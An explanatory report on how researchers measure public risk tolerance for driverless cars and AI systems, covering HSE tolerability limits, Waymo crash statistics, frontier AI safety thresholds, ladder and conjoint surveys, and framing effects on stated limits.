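# Methods for eliciting public risk tolerance for autonomous and AI systems

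## What risk tolerance means and how it can be measured

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a person or a public will put up with from a system, given its benefits and safeguards. Regulators rely on an estimate of it, often unstated, whenever they decide how often a machine may fail and how closely people must watch it. Researchers began measuring risk tolerance in the late 1960s, and they now apply much the same methods to driverless cars and to AI systems that advise people or act for them. Some researchers survey the public, some hold small group discussions, and some study how people already behave.

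Britain, for example, is now deciding how safe a driverless taxi must be before it may carry passengers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles and consider it when authorising a vehicle. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The draft statement, which the government published for comment in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), requires vehicles to be as safe as such drivers, but no safer. The comment period closed on 9 September, and the final version should reach Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers.

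In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, offered three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. When the government later proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

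People who disagree about such a standard may disagree about the failure rate, the oversight arrangement or the benefit. The failure rate is how often a system causes a stated harm or error, per trip, decision, person or year. The oversight arrangement is who can check, approve, appeal or stop what the system does. In the British scheme, nobody has to watch the road while the vehicle drives itself, but officials assess it beforehand, a regulator can impose sanctions afterwards, and the transport secretary must report on the whole fleet every year. As for the benefit, the government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, and argues that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that could help. Someone who rejects a given crash rate from a car that nobody supervises might accept it if a regulator could take the fleet off the road the next day. A survey question that mentions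 only the crash rate leaves each respondent to guess at the oversight and the benefit.

### Acceptable and tolerable risk

The usual vocabulary comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which first developed it for nuclear power stations. It distinguishes acceptable risks, which need no further reduction, from tolerable risks, which people put up with for the sake of a benefit while efforts to reduce them continue. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) shows risks in a triangle with three regions. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom, and the regulator would not usually demand that they be reduced further. Tolerable risks are in the middle, and whoever creates them must keep them as low as is reasonably practicable and review them from time to time. The top region contains risks that HSE would rule out whatever the benefit, barring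 exceptional reasons.

HSE set approximate boundaries for an individual's annual risk of death. A risk of one in a million separates the broadly acceptable from the tolerable. The upper limit of the tolerable is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE still relies on the framework.

Who imposes a risk, and why, can matter as much as its size. HSE remarked that the upper limits "rarely bite", because public concern about a hazard often decides the matter first. In the late 1990s, the use of gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is below the lowest boundary. HSE still pursued the problem because some of those deaths resulted from landlords skipping cheap safety checks on their tenants' heaters.

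The distinction also makes survey results easy to misread. A respondent who ticks "acceptable" may mean that the risk needs no more attention, or only that they will live with it for now, and these two meanings call for different regulation.

### Units and comparisons

A failure rate means little without its unit. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash record, and through March 2026 its cars had 0.71 crashes with an injury per million miles with no human driver. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.91. Suppose that an average trip is five miles long and that a regular rider takes 500 trips a year. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. The two rates then look like this:

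| Crashes in which anyone is hurt | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Per million miles | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Per million kilometres | 0.44 | 2.43 |
| Per trip | 1 in 282,000 | 1 in 51,000 |
| Per regular rider per year | 1 in 560 | 1 in 100 |
| Per month, over all those California rides | about 5 | about 30 |

Every row describes the same driving, but one in 282,000 sounds negligible, one in 560 less so, and five a month is more than one a week. Even the last row leaves out crashes with no rider aboard, and Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. A resident who counted every crash in the street would get nearly twice that figure.

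The choice of human benchmark matters as much as the unit. Waymo's human benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A car with two such crashes per million miles would be about as safe as the average driver in Phoenix and more than three times as safe as the average driver in San Francisco. The definition of a crash also affects the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It puts Waymo's crash rate for 2021 to 2024 at 68% below that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive reports the absolute figures as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 81% lower for crashes with injuries. For all crashes counted, it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

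All these comparisons are with human drivers as they are, including the drunk and the exhausted. The British government's draft principles instead set the threshold by comparison with unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules. Nobody has properly measured how safe such drivers are. Waymo explains that working out their crash rate requires knowing how many miles they drive, which is hard to find out.

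An absolute limit needs no human baseline, but showing that a fleet meets it may take an enormous amount of driving. For the regular rider above, who covers 2,500 miles a year, HSE's lower boundary of one death in a million per person per year works out at one death per 2.5 billion miles. Waymo's entire driverless record had reached 271 million miles by September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That is good evidence about injuries, but far too little to show that a fleet meets such a limit on deaths.

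### Kinds of safety threshold

A safety threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a system needs more safeguards or may not be deployed. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined several kinds for its expert respondents. A risk threshold states the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold refers to what a model can do and the safeguards adequate for it. A red line marks abilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. A training compute threshold refers only to the computing power used to train the model.

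Public risk tolerance bears most directly on the risk threshold. People can form a view about what probability of disaster is acceptable, but few could say what score on a technical test should stop a release. However, developers mostly work with capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain that companies cannot yet evaluate risk thresholds reliably, although these are more principled than capability thresholds. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

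The tolerated level of risk remains largely implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating exercise, treats a risk tolerance as fully quantitative only if it gives numbers for both severity and probability. One developer's framework scored 0% on this criterion. It described severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, but gave no probability for any specific risk. Many developers also report marginal risk, the difference a system makes relative to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines, including human performance.

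### Six ways of finding out

Most methods collect stated preferences, which are what people say they would accept or choose. The simplest method is a direct survey question. A researcher names a system and a harm, then either asks respondents for the highest failure rate they would accept or gives a rate and asks whether they would accept it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues used this approach for older technologies in the 1970s. The result is a typical limit or a risk acceptance rate, which is the share of respondents who accept a given level of risk.

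In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between two or more versions of a system whose features the researcher varies at random. For example, one version might fail less often and another might let a human intervene. Respondents don't have to state the most risk they would accept. From many such choices, the researcher estimates the effect of each feature and the trade-offs between them, such as how much higher a failure rate people would accept in return for a right of appeal.

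In a focus group, a moderator uses a prepared guide to lead a conversation among a handful of people. Participants give their reasons in their own words, including worries that no questionnaire writer had thought of, but the conversation cannot show how common those reasons are.

Two other methods give people time to learn before they answer. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again, ideally alongside a control group. The second survey records participants' considered opinions, and comparing the two surveys shows how far their opinions moved. In a citizens' assembly, or a smaller citizens' jury, organisers choose a panel by lottery, and its members learn and deliberate over several sessions. They then agree on joint recommendations, whereas participants in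 a deliberative poll each fill in their own questionnaire.

Revealed preferences are what people's choices imply they accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr made this approach well known in 1969. A researcher might study who rides in driverless taxis, what they pay, and whether they stop after a crash makes the news. Behaviour is harder to dismiss than what people say, but it also reflects price and convenience. The million and a half rides in California show what passengers will do under those conditions, but not what risk nearby cyclists would accept, because the cyclists made no choice that could be studied.

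### What an answer has to withstand

Before relying on any of these results, a regulator needs to check whether the answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, whether the sample resembles the public, whether people understood the risk, whether their answers predict their behaviour, and whether the answers can be turned into a rule. The British government's research on its taxi standard shows why each check matters. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), consultants held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with surveys before and after.

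Many participants found "careful and competent" reasonable but vague. One thought that half of all drivers already qualified. Support appeared to grow after the facilitators showed a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. The researchers concluded that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it in this way, and then described it as the standard of the very best drivers. But *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the phrase is also the ordinary legal test of whether a person is driving safely. Drivers don't have to be among the best to pass that test, so some of the support seems to have been a response to the graph rather than to the legal standard.

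The answers also differed between drivers and non-drivers. Most participants who drove thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The Department for Transport sensibly reports no percentages, because the sample was small and unrepresentative.

Participants had a limited grasp of real collision rates, and giving them the figures did not help much. Those who already trusted drivers thought the number of people killed and seriously injured was proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who did not trust them thought it was high. The workshops consisted of discussion, a video, questions to experts and exercises with cards, so they could not show what participants would do when a driverless taxi arrived. The answers are therefore open to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what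 they do when the choice is real.

The answers were also hard to turn into a rule. One suggestion was that the vehicles should drive better than the top 5% of drivers. In *Automated vehicles*, the government considered and rejected numerical targets of this sort because early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, crash risk differs between types of road, and collision statistics become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. But participants had mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting speed to the conditions. The government drew on these descriptions, and on similar ones from its earlier call for evidence, to write ten principles. Examiners can test a vehicle against many of them, though none contains a failure rate.

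## Surveys that ask directly for an acceptable failure rate

In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. For each item, respondents decided whether the present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than necessary. Those who thought it too high wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to become.

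The questionnaire defined an acceptable risk as one that was "good enough", meaning that any further safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. Lower speed limits, for example, make cars safer but have drawbacks. The instructions also warned respondents that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", much like voting on a road safety law without all the facts.

Half of the judgements in 1978 called for more safety, 40% found the present risk acceptable, and 10% allowed for more risk. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) report repeating the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online and wording close to the original. In the repeat, 26% of judgements called for more safety and 66% found the present risk acceptable. They suspect that many of the risks had fallen. But the League's members, a liberal and environmentally minded group,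 may also have had stricter standards than the online sample. The two surveys cannot separate these explanations.

In 2013, respondents who first rated each item's risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer on average, while those who first rated the benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. These are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very large answers, but the group that rated risks first had only 33 people. If half of that group had been content with cars as they were, the other half would have had to ask for cars about 62 times safer, on average, to produce the mean of 7.9.

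Other items on the list give more reason for caution. One group said skiing should be 12.1 times safer and the other said 7.1 times, but respondents wanted almost no improvement for handguns, which they rated the riskiest item. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions for the risks they rated highest and accepted somewhat more risk from things they considered beneficial. Neither pattern appeared in 2013, so the answers don't seem to reflect a steady trade-off between risk and benefit.

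Asking respondents how many times safer a system should be also assumes that they know how dangerous the activity already is. If someone overestimates road deaths tenfold and asks for cars that are ten times safer, the death rate they have in mind is the current one.

### A ladder of risks

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, avoided this problem by stating the risk to 499 people in China and asking whether they would accept it. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, then gave nearly the same questionnaire to 549 people in South Korea and analysed their answers together with the Chinese ones. Both papers therefore use the same Chinese survey, and only the Korean results are a new test.

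Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations. The researchers randomly assigned each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Both groups read statistics on road injuries and deaths. The second group also read a description of self-driving cars and was told that these cars would provide daily transport in the future.

Respondents then rated a series of frequencies for each of three harms: property damage, injury and death. For death, the eight frequencies ranged from one person in 1,000 per year to one in 10 million. The options for each frequency were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers counted only the last two as acceptance when calculating the risk acceptance rate for each frequency.

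Acceptance fell in almost a straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of the frequency. In other words, each tenfold rise in risk cost roughly the same number of percentage points. If *A* is the acceptance rate in per cent, *f* the frequency of the harm and *b* the number of points lost for each tenfold rise, the line is

*A* = *a* − *b* log₁₀ *f*

where *a* is a constant that fixes the height of the line. Solving for the frequency gives

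*f* = 10^((*a* − *A*)/*b*)

Setting *A* to 50 gives the frequency that half the sample accepts. The researchers did this for each kind of car and divided one frequency by the other. For deaths, the results were as follows:

| Deaths per 10 million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Level that half accept from human-driven cars | 100 | 21 |
| Level that half accept from self-driving cars | 22 | 5 |
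| Actual road deaths | 850 | 1,880 |
| **Ratios** | | |
| Accepted level, human-driven to self-driving | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual deaths to level accepted from human-driven cars | 8.5 | 90 |
| Actual deaths to level accepted from self-driving cars | 39 | 376 |

The ratio between the two kinds of car, averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. Liu and colleagues summarize this as a demand for self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Because participants were randomly assigned to read about one kind of car or the other, the difference is good evidence that people in these samples held the self-driving car to a stricter standard.

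The absolute levels vary much more between the two countries than the ratio does. The death rate that half of the Korean sample accepted was more than four times the rate that half of the Chinese sample accepted, whether a human or an automated system was driving. A regulator could write nearly the same relative standard for both countries, but a limit on deaths per person that satisfied half of the Korean respondents would be far too lax for half of the Chinese respondents.

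Even the ratio depends on how closely people attend to the numbers. Suppose that acceptance drops by 20 points for each tenfold rise in risk, and that at every risk level 13 fewer people in 100 accept the self-driving car than the human-driven one. The ratio is then 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. If respondents found the numbers hard to tell apart, so that acceptance dropped by only 10 points for each tenfold rise, the same 13-point gap would produce a ratio of about 20. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. When this makes acceptance fall more slowly as risk rises, people's demands look more extreme than they are.

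The choice of acceptance rate can matter even more. If acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for each tenfold rise in risk, a regulator who wanted 80% of people to accept the risk, instead of 50%, would have to set a limit about 32 times stricter. The survey results don't determine which percentage amounts to public consent.

### Rejecting the roads they use

South Korea had 8.5 times as many road deaths as half of its sample would accept from human drivers, and China had about 90 times as many as half of its sample would accept. Both samples were in effect rating their own country's roads as unacceptably dangerous, yet the interviewers met them in public, in malls and at bus stations, and most had presumably travelled there by road.

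The answer scale is part of the explanation. It counts a person as refusing a death rate if they find it "hard to accept" but put up with it because they need to get to work. In HSE's terms, that person is tolerating the risk, so the method measures something closer to acceptable risk than to tolerable risk. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who want the benefits of cars have to tolerate more risk than they call acceptable.

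The respondents' verdict on the roads is broadly in line with HSE's limits. China's rate of about one death per 5,300 people a year is above HSE's upper limit for the public of one in 10,000, and South Korea's, at about one in 11,800, is just below it. For self-driving cars, however, half of the Chinese sample would accept no more than one in 2 million, which is stricter than the level at which HSE would usually stop asking for improvements.

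"Four to five times as safe" compares the risk people said they would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they would accept from human drivers. It is easy to misread as a comparison with current road deaths, which are higher than people said they would accept. A self-driving fleet 4.5 times as safe as today's Korean traffic would cause about 190 deaths per 10 million people a year. That is more than eight times what half of the Korean sample would accept from self-driving cars, and nearly twice what they would accept from human drivers. In China, the same fleet would cause about 84 times the accepted level of deaths.

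Liu and colleagues try to cover both kinds of comparison. They propose that self-driving cars no safer than human drivers should count as unacceptable, that cars four to five times as safe might mark the boundary of the tolerable, and that broadly acceptable cars would be dozens to hundreds of times safer than current traffic. This is a reasonable sketch, but the researchers chose the labels. They did not ask people what risk they would tolerate while engineers worked on improvements, and they say the scheme is not ready for regulators to use.

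Respondents could also reject a rung on the ladder without giving anything up. The 1978 questionnaire at least reminded people that safety involves trade-offs. A strict standard for self-driving cars may itself lead to deaths by delaying their introduction. Liu and colleagues cite estimates by the policy researchers Kalra and Groves that admitting cars when they are only 10% safer than the average driver could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Respondents who knew this might still insist on a ratio of four or five, perhaps because they expect early crashes to put people off the technology altogether, but answers on the ladder don't show whether they would.

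### Distrust and fear

People may find the same number of deaths less acceptable from a self-driving car than from a human driver because they distrust the car or because it frightens them. To compare these explanations, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students and 273 South Korean students to imagine taking a taxi. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving car, both exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students then rated their feelings from 1 to 10.

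Among the Koreans, fear and dread averaged 3.5 for the human driver and 6.4 for the self-driving taxi. Trust was lower for the taxi (5.1 versus 6.2), as were acceptance of the risk (4.0 versus 4.6) and willingness to ride (4.6 versus 6.1). The Chinese students were not asked about willingness to ride, but showed the same pattern on the other measures.

The researchers then estimated how much of each difference was due to trust and how much to fear. Lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance of risk in both countries, whereas fear did not, even though the fear ratings changed much more. Both contributed to the difference in willingness to ride, fear more than trust. A person might therefore accept self-driving taxis as a risk to the public but still be too frightened to ride in one, so a survey about acceptance would be a poor forecast of demand.

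The students rated their trust in the car's driving after reading that it drove as safely as the average person, so those who still trusted it less may not have believed the figure. If respondents to the ladder were equally sceptical, part of the ratio of four to five reflects doubt about the stated numbers, and the ratio might shrink once the cars had a safety record that people believed. This is a conjecture, because the researchers measured trust without trying to change it, and probably few of their respondents had ridden in a self-driving car.

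To check the ratio, Liu and colleagues told another 120 young Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. These respondents accepted its risk about as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's (both averaged 4.6), though they still felt more fear. The result is consistent with a ratio of about five, but it is weak support. The researchers tested no other multiple, and they reused the human-driver answers from the earlier study instead of randomly assigning a new sample. A fivefold improvement in safety had also changed acceptance by only about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, so a multiple of three or eight might well have passed the same test.

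### An airline standard for AI

The Australian Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 tried to ask directly how safe AI in general should be, and 94% of its 933 respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, presents the results in an article for the University of Queensland (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). The technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, 2026, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*).

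Aviation is a vivid benchmark, but it is unclear how AI would meet it. Noetel gives the risk of death as one in 30 million per flight. For AI, the equivalent of a flight could be one conversation with a chatbot, a year of using it, or the entire development of the technology, and each would imply a very different limit. Most people probably think of aviation as very safe without having a figure in mind, and few respondents would say that AI should be less safe than an aeroplane. The 94% is therefore good evidence that Australians want a high standard, but it tells us little about what failure rate they would accept.

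Other questions in the survey included numbers. Eighty percent of respondents favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years if this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The question about delay improves on the ladder by including what people would give up for a lower risk, but few people can picture ten years without advanced AI. It also shows which of two risks people prefer, but not whether they find either acceptable, since someone who would wait ten years to reach 0.5% may still find 0.5% appalling. The question about the 1% risk comes closer to measuring a tolerated level because it specifies a probability and a benefit. But it tests only one level, like a single rung of Liu's ladder, so a respondent who refuses 1%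 might accept one in 1,000 or no risk at all.

Noetel's headline figure is that experts consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, as if five Dreamliner passenger jets crashed every day. Noetel does not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed from the article's other figures. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. At five crashes a day, that is about 330 deaths per crash, or roughly a full Dreamliner.

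The lowest forecast in the article is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. An average of 600,000 deaths a year over 75 years is 45 million deaths. For a 2% chance to produce 45 million expected deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people. Noetel also gives a figure of 30,000 times for AI experts. If that figure is based on the 12% at the top of the forecasters' range, it implies a death toll of about 2.8 billion. Both headline figures therefore seem to be ratios of expected deaths that assume a catastrophe would kill more than a quarter of humanity.

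Both figures are in deaths per year, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. The aviation figure is a count of people who died, drawn from billions of passenger journeys. The AI figure is a judgement of how likely an unprecedented event is, multiplied by an assumed death toll and spread evenly over the rest of the century. In most of the futures these forecasters imagine, the catastrophe never happens, and in a few, billions of people die, so no year would have a death toll equivalent to five plane crashes a day. Noetel's statement that Australians "currently face" this level of risk is therefore misleading.

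Forecasters also disagree about which catastrophes to count as AI risks. According to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some think AI is so connected to everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treat the main non-AI dangers as separate and so attribute a smaller share of the risk to AI. The same war or pandemic could therefore be included in one person's estimate of AI risk but not in another's.

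These problems do not eliminate the gap. If the forecast were a hundred times too high, the estimated risk from AI would still be 40 times that of aviation. But the ratio does not establish that AI is 4,000 times riskier than Australians will tolerate, because a respondent who wanted AI to be as safe as flying may have been thinking of a faulty medical chatbot rather than the end of civilisation.

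The survey contains a fairer comparison. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, even in return for a stable climate and 20 more years of life, while the most optimistic of the cited forecasters expect a 2% risk. By these forecasts, the risk is at least twice what half of the sample would accept. This ratio is far smaller than 4,000, but more disturbing because it compares two probabilities of catastrophe.

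### When there is no single rate to ask about

Deaths can be counted, but a system that gives legal advice can fail in ways that nobody would know how to place on a risk ladder. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) presented a representative sample of 488 Germans with scenarios about two uses of generative AI. In one, people consult a chatbot about a legal dispute. In the other, an AI tool replaces a human judge and proposes a settlement. EU law treats only the settlement tool as high-risk.

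The researchers wanted to know which risks and benefits people anticipated, whether they would accept the risks, and how they had weighed one against the other. Respondents named a wide range of risks and benefits. Kieslich and colleagues argue that the usual survey, which asks how risky an AI system is on a scale, hides this variety. Of two people who give "deciding on legal cases" the same high score, one may worry about wrongful convictions and the other about a lack of empathy. A regulator could reduce the first worry by limiting errors, but no error limit would help with the second. People may also have to live with a risk that somebody else chose, for example when the other side in a dispute uses AI to prepare its case.

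Questions about oversight raise a different problem, because the same answer can have more than one meaning. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025. They found that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, and nearly half gave it a ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", ahead of the US government, private firms and various partnerships. Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion. It could also mean that respondents had considered every institution on the list and trusted none of them. A government might explain the options better if the public has no opinion, but it would need to design a new institution if the public distrusts all of them.

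Fischhoff, who had helped invent the direct question, later argued that it could not settle what risk is acceptable. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) observes that people choose between courses of action rather than accepting risks in isolation. The same person will take more risk to overtake a slow car, and less by waiting to drive until the drunks have gone home. Fischhoff therefore suggests that it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk", and would call a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society.

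Fischhoff sees several obstacles to the obvious method, which is to ask every citizen whether a technology meets that test. The indirect costs and benefits are too complicated for most people to trace. Well-informed respondents who knew that a technology needed their consent would have reason to demand more than they wanted. Some people fear risk so much, and others so little, that no single rule could satisfy them all. Fischhoff also notes that "the fact that we have questions need not mean that our informants have answers," since many respondents have no settled view for a survey to record.

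These objections apply less to the surveys' comparisons than to their absolute limits. Exaggeration matters less when the researcher compares two groups who have the same reason to exaggerate, as in the experiment with human-driven and self-driving cars. That comparison can show that people want the machine to be safer, and roughly how much safer. The gap between Korean and Chinese answers shows how far the absolute limits can vary even when the questionnaire barely changes. Fischhoff's remedy was to question fewer people and give them much more help. A random sample of citizens would serve as a kind of jury, learn about the trade-offs, and be pressed on why they had ignored other risks in their own lives.

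## How wording and presentation change the answer

Even a well-briefed jury answers a question that someone else worded, and the wording can change its answer. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same facts differently. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

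To test whether wording changes the risk people say they will accept, a researcher writes two descriptions that convey the same facts, assigns people to them at random, and compares the limits they set. If the limits differ, neither can go into a rule as it stands, because part of the difference comes from the wording. The test fails if one description contains extra information, since people may then have good reason to set a different limit. It is weak if the same people see both descriptions, because they can make their answers match.

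### How much safer than a human driver

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 4,566 Americans in three studies how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first study, half of the 1,745 respondents considered a self-driving car, and the other half a human Uber or Lyft driver whose company published safety data. They used a 0-to-100 slider to show what share of the average driver's accidents the car or driver would have to avoid. Respondents also used the same scale to estimate what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

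Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did.

The slider's lowest setting stood for the average driver, so respondents could not rate their own driving as worse than average or agree to ride in a car that drove worse than average. Near the top of the scale, small movements meant large differences in safety. A setting of 50 meant a car twice as safe as the average driver, 75 meant four times, 90 meant ten times and 99 meant a hundred times. A respondent who chose 100 to mean "as safe as possible" was asking for a car that never has an accident.

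Shariff and colleagues attribute the 66% figure to the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. But on this scale most drivers really could be better than average. Suppose a fifth of drivers cause four-fifths of accidents. If everyone drove like the other four-fifths, 75% of accidents would disappear, so most drivers could truthfully answer 75.

The second study, with 896 respondents, avoided this problem by using percentile ranks. Respondents estimated what percentage of American drivers they were safer than and what percentage the car would have to be safer than. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so many respondents were overrating themselves.

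The new question about the car was less clear. Respondents first read a question about how much safer than the average human the car would have to be, illustrated with the lifetime risk of dying in a crash. They then used a slider to choose the percentage of drivers the car must be safer than, but its top setting was labelled "Only if it were 100% safe". A respondent who chose 90 might have wanted a car safer than nine drivers in ten, or one that cut deaths by 90%.

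In the example above, a car that outperformed only the worst fifth of drivers would avoid 75% of accidents, so 20 on the second slider and 75 on the first describe the same car. Yet the two studies had similar results. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first study treated the slider as a percentile rank anyway. Respondents were probably marking how strict they felt on a line from 0 to 100, so their answers are useful for comparing groups but cannot be converted into a crash rate.

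One result did change with the scale. In the first study, the odds of accepting a self-driving car at the 50 mark were about a quarter as high for people who rated their own driving above that mark as for people who rated themselves lower. In the second study, they were more than half as high. People's opinion of their own driving therefore predicted what they demanded of the car less strongly than the first study suggested.

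The third study tested whether people set strict standards for self-driving cars because they think they drive better than average. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online workers about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. This lowered people's average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but the standard they set for self-driving cars did not change significantly. Correcting people's view of their own driving is therefore unlikely to make them much more lenient towards the cars.

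Respondents in the third study wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, but this term only describes the preference. People may doubt the stated safety figure, or they may dislike having no control, which earlier research links to greater aversion. Not everyone shares this preference. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that drove as badly as the worst drivers, while only one would have accepted such a human driver.

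A similar gap appears in medicine. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that staff in a Danish radiology department would accept, on average, an error rate of 11.3% from human readers of knee scans but only 6.8% from an AI. The same 44 people answered both questions, starting with the one about human readers, so many may have used their first answer as a starting point for the second. The analysis left out one other person, who would have accepted an 80% error rate from the AI. Including that person would raise the average for AI to about 8.4%, which shows how much one answer can change the average in a small group.

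How a company presents a product may also affect how harshly people judge the product's failures. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded more damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If people come to see driverless cars as safety devices, each crash could feel like a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues therefore suggest that companies talk more about convenience, though they did not test whether this would change what people tolerate.

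### Errors, deaths and percentages

Vicente and Matute ran a stricter test of framing. They asked 175 Spanish-speaking students to play clinicians and sort images of tissue samples, with an AI recommending an answer for each. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same type.

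On those ten samples, students made errors 13% of the time after reading "20% wrong", 20% after "80% correct" and 29% with no information. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise errors over accuracy. The only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of those trials. The experiment is therefore better evidence for warning people about errors than for choosing one wording over the other. With 50 to 65 students in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate framing effect.

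Vicente and Matute summarise earlier results, which are mixed. Lacson and colleagues found that people searching for letters on a screen used an automated aid differently depending on whether it was described as "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings, though people who saw either figure trusted the AI less than people who saw none.

Students may also have misread the figures. Those who had read "80% correct" later estimated the AI's error rate at 35% on average, compared with 27% among those who had read "20% wrong". This gap could arise if only seven of the 52 students in the first group confused accuracy with error and answered 80 instead of 20. All these experiments measured how much people relied on an AI. A survey about tolerable error rates might be more sensitive to wording, because respondents do not gain experience of the system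 through a task. But experience does not always correct a first impression. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied the description of a language model's abilities while keeping the model fixed, and found that users' ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.

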